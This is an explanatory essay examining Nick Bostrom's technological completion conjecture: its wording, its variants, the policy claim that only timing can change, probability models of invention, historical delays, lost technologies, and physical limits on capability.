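# The technological completion conjecture: will every possible technology eventually be developed?

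## What the conjecture says and what follows from it

The technological completion conjecture is the claim that, as long as people keep doing science and engineering, they will eventually gain every important power that technology could give them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and formulated it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), an essay he had circulated as a draft in 2007. In the essay, he sorts possible human futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a lasting plateau and a "posthuman" condition, and he uses the conjecture as an aid to forecasting. Nobody can predict the order in which inventions will come over the next several centuries, but if all the important ones come eventually, a forecaster can set the order aside and ask what is physically possible.

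People have since also used the idea in arguments about policy. When someone proposes to stop or defund research that might lead to a dangerous technology, opponents reply that another country or company will build it sooner or later, so the most a government can do is change the date. People who reply this way usually assume something like the conjecture, but their claim is much stronger, as the conjecture's exact wording shows.

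### The wording

Bostrom's sentence is a conditional. It opens with a proviso, "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", and under that proviso he claims that people will obtain all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Write D for the proviso and C for the set of important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The claim is then:

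*If D, then for every capability c in C there is some date t by which people have obtained c.*

The date t has no upper limit, so a capability that arrives in the year 12,000 fits the conjecture as well as one that arrives next spring. Each capability has its own date. If C is finite, all the capabilities will have arrived by the latest of those dates. If C is infinite, there may be no date by which all of them have arrived, even though each one eventually does.

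The proviso, or continuation condition, concerns whether development efforts continue, not whether they succeed. If laboratories all over the world kept working forever and some important capability still never came, the condition would hold and the conjecture would be false. If humanity died out next century or gave up research, the condition would fail, but this would not refute the conjecture, because a conditional can't be refuted by a case where its "if" part is false. The condition also concerns development as a whole. If every government permanently stopped work on one weapon but carried on with everything else, development would not have ceased, and the conjecture would still imply that somebody eventually gets the capability that weapon would provide. Bostrom does not say how little activity would count as development having "effectively" ceased.

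Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone could build it today. He uses "technology" broadly to mean useful know-how that people can pass on, including language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. He adds in a footnote that a particular farmer's tractor is, strictly, a technological artefact, while the technology is the information people need to produce tractors. In this sense, a country that scraps its last tractor but keeps the blueprints still has the technology. It is less clear whether the country still has the capability to plough by machine, and this matters when states destroy a weapon but cannot destroy the knowledge of how to make it.

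To judge whether a technology is possible before it exists, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which means working out from established physics, by derivation or computer simulation, how a device would behave. He concedes that the method does not always give a clear yes or no. So even a reader who accepts the conjecture cannot infer that an imagined machine will one day exist until someone shows that the machine is possible.

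That leaves "important basic capabilities". A capability is something that technology lets people do, and a design is a particular device or process that lets them do it. Flying is a capability, and balloons, airships, aeroplanes and helicopters are designs that provide it. People obtained the capability in 1783, when a balloon carried two men over Paris, 120 years before the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The great passenger airships have since disappeared, but that does not count against the conjecture, because people can still fly. Bostrom also notes that people who obtain a capability will not necessarily use it in any particular way, or at all. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and then stopped, although people still knew how to do it.

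The supersonic case also shows that the conjecture is imprecise. Supersonic passenger travel could count as a basic capability or just as faster flying, and Bostrom defines neither "basic" nor "important". The conjecture is nearly impossible to doubt if capabilities are described broadly ("moving people quickly over long distances"), but it is probably false if they are described narrowly ("crossing the Atlantic by airship with a thousand passengers aboard"), since people who have aeroplanes have little reason to develop such an airship. A defender can also dismiss any counterexample as unimportant. Anyone who argues from the conjecture should therefore specify the list of capabilities first, and should not assume that a claim about a capability also applies to the particular design they want or fear.

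### Weaker and stronger versions

Bostrom first offers a more cautious expectation, then calls the conjecture a "bolder version" of it. In an Oxford talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) words the conjecture more loosely, with the collapse of civilization as the only exception. *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, has a stronger wording than any of Bostrom's.

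| Version | Condition | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, cautious version | development continues on a broad front | most important basic capabilities |
| Bostrom, the conjecture | development efforts do not effectively cease | all important basic capabilities |
| Bostrom, Oxford talk | civilization does not collapse | all possible technologies of general use |
| EA Forum, as edited in March 2023 | development efforts do not cease | all technological capabilities that physics allows |

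The cautious version has a stronger condition than the conjecture, as well as a weaker conclusion. It requires development to continue "on a broad front", which rules out a future in which research shrinks to one or two favoured fields. The conjecture requires only that efforts not cease, yet it concludes "all" rather than "most". A civilization that went on developing only medicines has arguably not ceased its efforts, so under the conjecture it would still end up with everything. Many people who find the conjecture attractive probably have something closer to the cautious version in mind. Bostrom writes that one may find the underlying idea plausible without thinking the conjecture strictly true, and then look for the exceptions.

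In the talk, Bostrom refers to technologies instead of the essay's capabilities, and he leaves out the possibility that a civilization stops developing technology without collapsing. The first version of the EA Forum entry followed Bostrom almost word for word, but later edits removed "important basic" and replaced "some possible technology" with a reference to the laws of physics. These edits make the claim much harder to believe. A machine that carves chess pieces out of frozen mercury would break no law of physics, but there is no reason to expect that anyone will ever build one. A particle collider as wide as the galaxy would break no law of physics either, but there may never be enough material to build it. Unlike the forum's wording, Bostrom's mention of material constraints would seem to exclude the collider.

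### Two ways of being false

Bostrom insists that the conjecture is not a tautology, and he describes two situations in which it would be false.

The first is difficulty. A capability might be possible, meaning that a working device would break no physical law and need no unobtainable material, yet be so hard to develop that people never succeed however long they try. Showing that a finished device would work does not show that people could reach it through feasible steps from the tools they already have. Bostrom notes in passing that theorists could study such pathways as well as the devices.

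The other possibility is that people neglect a technology they could develop, even though research continues elsewhere, and so never gain an important capability that depends on it. This would refute the conjecture only if the technology had no substitute, since the conjecture still holds if people reach the same capability by another route. The idea behind the conjecture is that neglect does not last, because either an indirect route opens up or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box of finite volume, which represents the space of possible capabilities. How one pours determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box fills if one keeps pouring. The comparison clarifies his claim but is not evidence that research behaves like sand. Gravity pulls sand off the heap and into the empty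 corners, and a defender of the conjecture has to find something that does the same for research.

Neither kind of failure would be easy to observe. The conjecture sets no deadline, so a capability that is still missing after a thousand years is not a counterexample, since it may yet be developed. Refuting the conjecture would require showing that the capability will never be developed. History can therefore bear on the question only indirectly, through evidence of how long neglect tends to last and what ends it, and most of the case for or against the conjecture has to rest on an account of causes.

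### From the conjecture to "only timing and order"

The idea that policy can affect only the timing and order in which technologies arrive is older than the conjecture. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can affect the rate of development and "potentially the sequence". Bostrom was blunter in the Oxford talk, where he said that, given the conjecture, people will have to confront dangers such as machine superintelligence anyway, and "all our choice really concerns is the sequence in which we confront them".

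Set out step by step, the inference runs as follows.

1. Scientific and technological development will not effectively cease.
2. If it does not, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. (This is the conjecture.)
3. So people will obtain every such capability, whatever policy anyone adopts.
4. If policy cannot change whether people obtain a capability, it can change only when they obtain it, and hence the order in which capabilities arrive.
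5. So policy can change only timing and order.

Premises 1 and 2 support the claim in step 3 that people will obtain every such capability, but not the added claim that they will do so "whatever policy anyone adopts". A family may be certain to have dinner tonight only because the cook has decided to make it. The added claim would follow only if both premises held under every policy, and premise 1, that development will continue, might not. A war, an engineered pandemic or, in principle, a worldwide decision to give up development could end it, and policy affects the odds of all three.

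The conjecture itself holds up better in this respect because, as Bostrom states it, the capabilities people eventually attain do not depend on the paths research takes in the short term. But he limits this independence to the short term, so it does not cover a ban that lasted ten thousand years.

Step 4 has a different fault. It assumes that people can influence only whether and when a capability arrives. Bostrom argues that even if every technology did arrive, the results may depend on the order of development, the social, legal and cultural frameworks in which people deploy technologies, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. For example, two worlds could develop aircraft in the same year and at the same point in the sequence of inventions, but one might have safety inspectors and a treaty against bombing cities while the other had neither. Most people would care a great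 deal which one they lived in.

The conjecture is also limited to important basic capabilities. Even if it is true, policy may permanently determine which designs people use and which minor capabilities they never acquire.

It is misleading to say that "only" the timing of a technology can change, because the conjecture sets no deadline. A delay of a thousand years counts as a change of timing, but for everyone who lives and dies during the delay, it has the same effect as a prohibition.

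The argument still supports a conclusion much weaker than step 5. If the conjecture holds under every policy that leaves development running, then no such policy can permanently prevent people from developing an important basic capability. A permanent ban on one such capability would therefore eventually fail if research continued everywhere else.

Nielsen raises a different objection to Bostrom's 2002 argument. Bostrom worried that no ban can be watertight, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and that a single breach could be fatal with some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots. Nielsen replies that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. He offers the plausible example of certain kinds of nuclear technology, which opponents may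 have stopped, or delayed for a long time, by making them too expensive to pursue, without an outright legal ban. This example weakens the confident claim that nobody can stop a lucrative technology. It does little to weaken the conjecture itself, since the reactors may still be built, and people can get electricity by other means.

Attributing the blunt version to Bostrom would be unfair. His remark about sequence comes from one step in a chain of arguments about funding nanotechnology, meant to show how each new consideration can reverse the previous advice. At that step the advice is to oppose extra funding, but at the next it is not to oppose it, because opposition would antagonise the scientists whose help one needs.

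His considered view is in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*, which came out in the same year. He repeats the conjecture there word for word but uses it for a different purpose. Scientists often say that blocking research is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology regardless, and Bostrom argues that this futility doesn't follow even if the conjecture is true. Development might cease before technological maturity, the state in which capabilities are close to the highest feasible level, and he thinks this possibility is especially relevant where human survival is at stake. Even if every capability is eventually developed, it still matters when, by whom and in what context, and funding decisions can affect all three. He then turns to differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His one lapse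 in the passage is to summarize the conjecture, just before stating it, as the idea that people will eventually develop all relevant *technologies*, which blurs the distinction between capability and design that his own wording of the conjecture keeps.

### A kind of technological determinism

Technological determinism is a loose family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic, or shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. It combines two independent questions, which the economist Robert Heilbroner separated in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?": whether technologies arrive in a more or less fixed sequence, and whether the technology of an age imposes a particular form of society.

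Accepting the conjecture doesn't require answering yes to either question. Bostrom makes a claim about where technological development ends up, but leaves open how it gets there. He accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all, with a slow trickle of invention instead. He also accepts that there may be forks at which quite different technological systems develop. About society, he says only that technological capability does much to set the ground rules, and he thinks one can hold this view without any strong form of determinism.

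The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that determinists and their opponents, who stress how social choices shape technology, may each be right at a different scale. An observer of one firm or ministry over a few years sees people choosing, but many of those choices may cancel out over centuries and across the whole world. The conjecture concerns this larger scale. A case study in which engineers or officials shaped a technology as they wished therefore does not refute it, and the conjecture is a poor guide to any particular decade. Dafoe also proposed that economic and military competition causes the long-run pattern by narrowing the paths that are viable for rival societies.

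## Why a neglected capability might still be developed

At any given time, nobody is working on most of the things that people could try to build. If the conjecture is true, people must eventually develop the important ones, whether through effort or luck. Researchers may discover a capability while studying something else, or general progress may make it cheap enough for a hobbyist to develop. Rivalry between states or firms may give somebody a reason to want it. People who have lost a capability may also rediscover it. All of these things happen, but the conjecture is true only if they keep happening for as long as any important capability is missing.

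### Indirect routes and general progress

Many inventions come out of work on something else. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has been building a "historical tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, and in the magazine Asterisk he follows one line from silk to graphene. The search for artificial silk led to rayon. Cellophane came from a very similar manufacturing process, Scotch tape followed in 1930, and in 2004 physicists used sticky tape to peel off graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Another line begins in the 1850s with the Geissler tube, a gas-filled glass curiosity that glowed in attractive colours. It led to the discovery of X-rays and, in 1904, to the diode from which the electronics industry grew. A government in 1860 could not have withheld money from X-ray research, because nobody knew X-rays existed.

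These stories show that indirect routes exist, but not that every important capability has one. The tree records only the routes people took. If sticky tape had been the only way to graphene, its discovery would have depended on a string of lucky accidents, and a rerun of history might well not produce it. The conjecture is more likely to hold if many routes lead to the same capability. Clancy gives a reason to expect this in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* Nature may have a small set of universal regularities that people can discover along many different paths. He thinks early accidents strongly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually.

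The researcher Matthijs Maas puts more weight on divergence. In *No True Scotland*, he discusses premodern societies that developed surprisingly different technologies, and he argues that there are more viable paths of technological development than people assume. It is unclear whether this supports the completion conjecture, because more paths may mean more ways to reach a given capability but also more technologies that any one civilization never develops.

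General progress makes the neglected route itself easier to follow. Bostrom has in mind better instruments and better scientific understanding, which people develop for other purposes and can then apply to the neglected problem. Weather forecasting is an example from Fortier-Dubois's tree. Before the telegraph, reports of a storm travelled more slowly than the storm, so forecasters could have done little however much money they had. With the telegraph, they could get the reports in time.

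Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the chance of developing a capability in a given year is proportional to the effort devoted to it divided by its difficulty. If effort halves over a century while general progress cuts the difficulty to a quarter of its original level, the chance doubles. If general progress cuts the difficulty only to three quarters, the chance falls by a third. So the conjecture depends on whether difficulty falls faster than effort. Difficulty doesn't always fall, because a neglected field may need specialised tools and skills that nobody else maintains.

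Even a very easy invention needs somebody who wants it. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, argues that an invention must be technically possible and have a market. Indirect routes and general progress help make a capability technically possible, but they do little to get it developed if nobody would pay for it or use it.

### Competition

Dafoe argues that competition creates demand for technology, in an account of long-run technological change he calls military–economic adaptationism. When a state's or firm's choice of technology makes it richer or stronger in war, rivals that chose differently must copy it or risk losing their customers, their territory and perhaps their independence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about the risks of incremental AI development, quotes a similar 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that when states compete,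 "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if it makes people worse off.

On this view, if one country's military leaders neglect a useful weapon, other countries may still develop it. Some evidence supports this mechanism. The political scientist Helen Milner finds that international competition has led countries to adopt new technologies, and that governments promoted adoption partly because they worried about rising foreign competition.

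But adopting a technology is easier than inventing one. Competition can select only among things people have already tried, and it doesn't reliably make them try new ones. Eighteenth-century India had constant warfare, and its armies quickly adopted the latest weapons and tactics, yet most of the innovations came from the West. Farmers in early modern Europe sold their produce in highly competitive markets but achieved almost no productivity growth. Competition seems to spread inventions more reliably than it produces them. This still supports the conjecture somewhat, because wider adoption exposes a technology to more people who might build on it.

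Competition also favours only capabilities that give one rival an advantage over another. New antibiotics would benefit everyone, but a firm earns little from a drug that doctors hold in reserve for the worst infections. A defender of the conjecture can't appeal to competition to argue that capabilities of this kind will be developed, and some of them are surely important.

The historian Alex Roland denies that technology is inevitable, even in the case of weapons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reports that he compares technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through. They choose once when they invent something and again when they decide whether to adopt it. Dafoe could accept this and reply that a state that forgoes a weapon will sooner or later face one that has it. This reply is stronger when the weapon gives a larger advantage. If a weapon is only slightly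 better than the alternatives, a state can do without it for a very long time.

### What "eventually" requires

Indirect routes, general progress and competition all bear on the yearly chance of invention, which is the probability that people obtain a capability in a given year if they have not obtained it before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. Write h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for the chances in successive years. The capability is still missing after n years only if every one of those years went by without it, and the probability of that is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). When the yearly chances are small, this is very close to

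*exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).*

The probability that a capability never arrives depends on the sum of its yearly chances of being developed. If the chance is a constant 1% a year, the sum reaches 1 after a century, and there is a 37% probability that the capability is still missing. After 500 years, the sum is 5 and that probability is 0.7%.

The 1% figure is close to an estimate in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, where Clancy tentatively suggests that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being independently reinvented within the next decade, or about 0.8% a year. Repeated invention is one sign that different people's research converges. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. But Clancy's estimate is for things that somebody did invent, so the chance for a neglected capability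 is probably lower.

Even a very low chance of development is compatible with the conjecture if it stays constant. At one in a million a year, the yearly chances would sum to 10 after ten million years, and the capability would almost certainly have arrived. But if the chance falls quickly enough, the capability may never arrive. Suppose the chance is 1% a year during the first century and halves each century after that. The centuries then contribute 1, ½, ¼ and so on to the sum, which never exceeds 2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, people would never develop about 13.5% of such capabilities, even if they continued research forever. Completion therefore requires the sum to grow without limit, which a long time alone does not guarantee.

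A yearly chance of development that falls over time can still be enough if it falls slowly. The table adds a case in which the yearly chance after t years is 1/(100 + t). It starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after nine centuries.

| Yearly chance | Missing after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0% |
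| 1/(100 + t) after t years | 50% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 1%, halving each century | 37% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 13.5% |

The slowly fading pattern can arise without anyone losing interest. Suppose each capability has a constant yearly chance of being developed, but these chances vary widely around an average of 1%, with many far below it. People develop the easier capabilities first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard on average, and the yearly chance of developing one of them falls. If the chances follow an exponential distribution, this decline matches the pattern exactly, even though every capability will eventually be developed.

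After 500 years, the two patterns in which the yearly chance fades leave 17% and 14.4% of capabilities missing. A historian could hardly tell them apart from the records, but the conjecture is true in one case and false in the other. The record of past inventions therefore cannot show whether the conjecture is true without some theory of why the yearly chance should stay high enough. General progress would tend to raise that chance. It would fall if substitutes removed the demand, or if the people with the relevant skills retired and nobody replaced them.

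The conjecture is also hard to satisfy because it requires all important capabilities to arrive. If 1,000 capabilities were each 99% likely to arrive, independently of one another, then on average ten never would, and the chance of getting all 1,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. For an even chance of getting them all, each would have to be about 99.93% likely.

In reality, the chances of developing different capabilities are linked, because better instruments help with many problems at once and a collapse of research would hurt nearly all of them. In the extreme case, where either all 1,000 are developed or none is, the chance of developing all of them is 99%, although the average number missing is still ten. So 0.004% is not a realistic estimate for the actual world. The calculation does show that "most" and "all" are very different predictions, because the same assumptions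 that make Bostrom's cautious version nearly certain can make the conjecture itself nearly certain to be false.

### How long inventions have waited

In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, tried to measure the delay between when people could plausibly have invented something and when they did. He took 166 inventions and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, work out whether people could have invented each one earlier, given the materials, tools and knowledge it needed. Most of the delays were short. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *Ideas Behind Their Time*, gives the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio, which existed from about 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s, but the Wright brothers didn't fly until 1903.

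A few inventions came much later than they could have. Tabarrok lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, and the Jacquard loom and canning as quite far behind. Chemists had been making ether for about three centuries before surgeons began using it as an anaesthetic in the 1840s. Patients had every reason to want it throughout that time, so both of Crawford's gates appear to have been open.

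Such a delay may not need a special explanation. If an invention had an 8% chance of being made each decade, there would be about an 8% chance of it taking 300 years or longer by chance alone. Crawford similarly says that asking why something took so long is interesting only if it took abnormally long.

The dates may be unreliable because an AI model trained on accounts of how an invention turned out may overlook obstacles that the inventors had to overcome, or may treat a path as obvious because somebody later took it. Potter published the full prompt and the output for every invention, so specialists can check the reasoning case by case.

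A more basic limitation is that the sample contains only things that people invented. Tabarrok finds it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible, but the study can support this only for technologies that have arrived. Suppose 1,000 capabilities all become plausible in the same year. Half have a 5% chance of being developed each year, and the other half have a 0.01% chance. After two centuries, people would have developed practically all of the first half and about ten of the second. A researcher who studied those 510 inventions would find that about 90% had arrived within 50 years of becoming plausible, but the sample would omit the 490 capabilities that were still undeveloped.

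Long delays are uncommon in Potter's list, which is good evidence that people don't usually overlook feasible inventions for centuries and then stumble on them. His results are weak evidence of how many capabilities people are overlooking now.

### Loss and rediscovery

When people lose a technology, historians can study whether they recovered it and how long they took, which is close to rerunning its development. The capability was certainly possible, because somebody once had it. The conjecture requires people to obtain each important capability but not to keep it, so a loss does not refute it. But a loss may delay or prevent other inventions that would have built on the lost one.

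Kelly claimed in 2011 that no species of technology had ever gone globally extinct. In his book *What Technology Wants*, he wrote that people who look closely at a supposedly dead technology almost always find somebody who still makes it, such as hand spinners in Bolivia or builders of oxcarts in Burma. People on the internet offered eight-track players, radium suppositories and the boarding bridges of Roman warships as counterexamples, but all of these turned out to survive in some form.

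In *Technically Lost*, Maas (2026) tests the claim by surveying lost technologies. He distinguishes between losing every example of a device, the recipe for it, the industry that could make it, and even the memory that it existed. He then excludes legends such as Archimedes' heat ray, technologies that people stopped making but could easily make again, and lost designs that something else has since matched. For example, nobody knows the recipe for Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon, but napalm has since matched it. The technologies that remain don't look like important basic capabilities. His list of those that are lost and still unequalled has one entry, the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music. Elsewhere he gives a second example, the method by which the Italian Egyptologist Girolamo Segato turned corpses to stone in the early nineteenth century.

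This supports Kelly, but the evidence has a gap much like the one in Potter's sample, because nobody can list a technology that everyone has forgotten. Maas calls such cases "dark matter" losses and includes them with several question marks, and one of his examples suggests that they occur. Printers in the Middle East used tin plates from the ninth to the fourteenth century, and later generations forgot the industry so completely that historians rediscovered it only recently.

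Many of the losses in the survey were temporary, but some lasted a very long time. The cities of the Indus Valley had large-scale sanitation, which nobody matched until the Romans 2,500 years later. According to the forum post *how humanity forgot more than it ever knew*, precision gearing like that in the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator from about 100 BCE, then disappears from the record for over a millennium. Texts about geared machines survived, but scribes who did not understand the drawings copied the angled teeth as square ones, so the machines they drew would not have worked. The Middle East went without wheeled carts from about the fifth century to the nineteenth, but people there still had the capability to transport goods because they used camels, so only a design was lost.

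Gaps this long would be unlikely if the yearly chance were 1%, since the average wait would then be a century. But they come mostly from societies with far fewer inventors and much poorer communications than today's, so they may be a poor guide to the future. Knowing that something once worked can also shorten the search. Maas notes that the American thermonuclear test of 1952 is generally thought to have spurred the Soviet project, because it proved that such a bomb was possible. But such knowledge is not always enough. The Arabs and Bulgars never managed to copy Greek fire, even though they captured Byzantine fireships.

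Modern industry can also lose the knowledge of how to make something. FOGBANK is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads of the 1970s and 1980s. When the government decided in 1996 to refurbish the warheads, nearly everyone who had made the material had retired or left, and they had kept very few records. Maas reports that engineers worked out how to make it again in the early 2000s. In *we rarely lose technology*, Fortier-Dubois considers it unclear whether they succeeded, since the details are still secret.

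Know-how can also be lost without secrecy. NASA had kept all the design documents for the F-1, the engine that powered the Saturn V moon rocket, yet engineers who returned to it in 2013 had to redesign almost the whole engine. The original builders had made each engine by hand, through trial and error, and had not written down all their adjustments. Some parts needed tools that no longer existed, and the designers had never fully understood some of the engine's behavior. Maas is struck by how fast such know-how disappears, sometimes within little more than a decade after production stops. These cases show that neglect can make a capability harder to get, although in both, people who wanted it back had a great deal to start from.

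Fortier-Dubois argues that people document important technologies or can take surviving examples apart, and that when they truly lose one, it is usually because they no longer care about it. The cure for scurvy is an exception. A trial in 1747 showed that citrus fruit worked, and by 1799 lemon juice was standard issue in the Royal Navy. In 1860 the navy switched to a substitute that did not work, and over the following decades it lost its understanding of the cure, which researchers rediscovered only in the early 1900s. The navy had good reason to care, since scurvy killed sailors, but nobody yet knew about vitamin C, so nobody could tell which property of lemon juice mattered.

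The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that whole populations can lose useful skills in a similar way. His example, in a 2004 paper, is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Early Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but by the time Europeans arrived their descendants did neither. In Henrich's model, learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these lucky improvements. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

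*−α + β(0.577 + ln N),*

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill declines whenever N is below a critical size. If α is nine times β, for instance, the critical size is about 4,500 people, so a population of a few thousand would slowly lose a difficult craft that a larger one could keep and improve.

Critics dispute both the model and the Tasmanian case. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' simpler tools may have suited their circumstances, in which case they gave up equipment they no longer needed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that models of this kind make doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't show the expected link between population size and the complexity of tools. Some accounts add that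 the Tasmanians even forgot how to make fire, but Fortier-Dubois concluded that this is probably false or at least controversial.

The dispute matters for the conjecture because, if Henrich is right, the chances of inventing technologies and of keeping them depend on how many people can learn from one another. Seliger (2017), in *Lost technologies, Seveneves, and The Secret of Our Success*, applies the idea to a novel in which a handful of people survive a catastrophe in space. He doubts they could keep making microchips or nuclear reactors, because the knowledge is spread across thousands or even millions of specialists. A world of eight billion people in constant contact is in no danger of repeating Tasmania's losses, whatever caused them, but a much smaller and more divided world might be.

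## Whether the set of possible capabilities is finite and reachable

Bostrom compares research to sand filling a box, which he stipulates is "large but finite". If technology kept opening up new capabilities faster than people developed the old ones, research could continue forever without coming close to finishing. The conjecture could still be true, because researchers could cover an endless list by trying the first item, then the first two, then the first three and so on, which would give every item unlimited attempts. But forecasters could not use the conjecture to describe a final state.

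### Technological maturity

Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for something close to that final state. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, he defined it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. This definition assumes that a maximum exists, but a mature civilization only has to come close to it. Such a civilization could still lack a few important capabilities, so maturity is easier to reach than completion.

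Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers how people would live at technological maturity, when human labour would be obsolete and human nature "entirely malleable". The capabilities he expects include cures for all diseases, the reversal of ageing, manufacturing with atomic precision, self-replicating space probes and the copying of human minds into computers. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, mentions nanobots that would condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI-directed brain editing that would give them new skills without study. *New Book Summary*, from the website To Summarise, adds "autopotency", the ability to modify oneself and one's own mental states. It also notes that no invention could end the scarcity of status, because people can't all rank above one another.

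Some of Bostrom's examples are designs rather than capabilities. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, quotes his idea of an "exoskin", an invisible layer of sensors that would make a hand pull back from a hot plate without pain. The capability is avoiding injury without pain, which safer surroundings would also partly provide.

### Showing that something is possible before anyone can build it

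Nobody can build most of these things today, so the claim that they are possible needs other support, which Drexler's theoretical applied science is meant to provide. According to Nanotechnology Now, he describes this method, which he also calls exploratory engineering, in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book on molecular machines. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says it explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than what people will do by a certain date.

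The engineer picks a device simple enough for established physics to describe, allows a generous margin for every uncertain quantity, and calculates how the device would perform if all the uncertainties went the wrong way. If it would still work, the capability is possible. One working design is enough to show this, so the engineer can choose a clumsy one that is easy to analyse. A failed design proves very little, because a different one might succeed.

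Drexler's example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the principles of space rockets decades before anyone flew one. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published the equation

*Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),*

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass after it has burned its fuel. Getting into low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce an exhaust speed of about 4.5. The rocket must therefore weigh about *e*^(9.4/4.5), or eight times, as much at launch as it does when empty, so about 88% of it has to be propellant. That is difficult but breaks no physical law, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. His equation could not tell anyone how to make the pumps or keep the engine from melting.

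Drexler's own proposals for building products by putting molecules exactly where they are needed have had a more mixed reception. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* finds no obvious errors in his book *Nanosystems* and no obvious breach of physical law, but it sees serious practical difficulties and suggests that other approaches could work, including some that borrow operating principles from living cells. According to Drexler's summary of a 2006 US National Research Council report, quoted in The New Atlantis, the committee accepted the physics behind his analysis but considered theoretical calculations insufficient. The committee had a point, since a safety margin protects only against the uncertainties that the engineer thought of. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay sympathetic to Drexler, says that critics shouldn't judge such work as if it were ordinary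 product development, and that some enthusiasts' hopes for early devices distract from its real value, which is in finding out what is possible rather than when it will be built.

### Limits from physics

Known physics also sets upper limits, which are the best reason to think that a maximum exists. Matter and signals cannot travel faster than light, which moves at 299,792 kilometres per second. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 192 kilometres per second in 2024 with help from the Sun's gravity. Future spacecraft can therefore be at most about 1,560 times as fast, which is fewer than 11 doublings.

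Whether a capability is possible can also depend on exactly how it is described. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so no crew can get there within a year of launch by Earth's calendar. But clocks on a very fast ship run slow relative to clocks on Earth, and at 99.9% of the speed of light the crew would age only about ten weeks on the way. "Reaching the nearest star in under a year" therefore breaks no physical law if the time is measured on the ship.

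Computing has a limit of its own. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to

*1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.*

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, uses about 1,000 watts to carry out roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, or about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. At Landauer's limit, the same energy would erase about 150 million bits. A single operation erases far fewer than that. If it erases 10,000, which is only a guess, chips of this kind could become about 15,000 times more efficient, or double in efficiency about 14 times, before they reach the limit.

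Landauer's limit is less absolute than the speed of light. It falls in proportion to temperature, although cooling a computer on Earth also takes energy. It also applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer could do most of its work reversibly, without erasing any. So the limit rules out some designs for very efficient computing, but others may still be possible.

### Endless combinations

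Limits on speed or efficiency do not limit the number of different things people could make. A designer who can include or leave out each of 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. If a billion people each tested a billion combinations a second, they would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Ten more components would raise that to about 41 million years.

"Recombinant Growth" (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, builds a theory of growth on this. In his model, people cross existing ideas in pairs, much as plant breeders cross varieties, and some of the crosses produce useful new ideas that people can cross in turn. The table shows a simplified version that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that one new pair in a hundred produces a useful idea.

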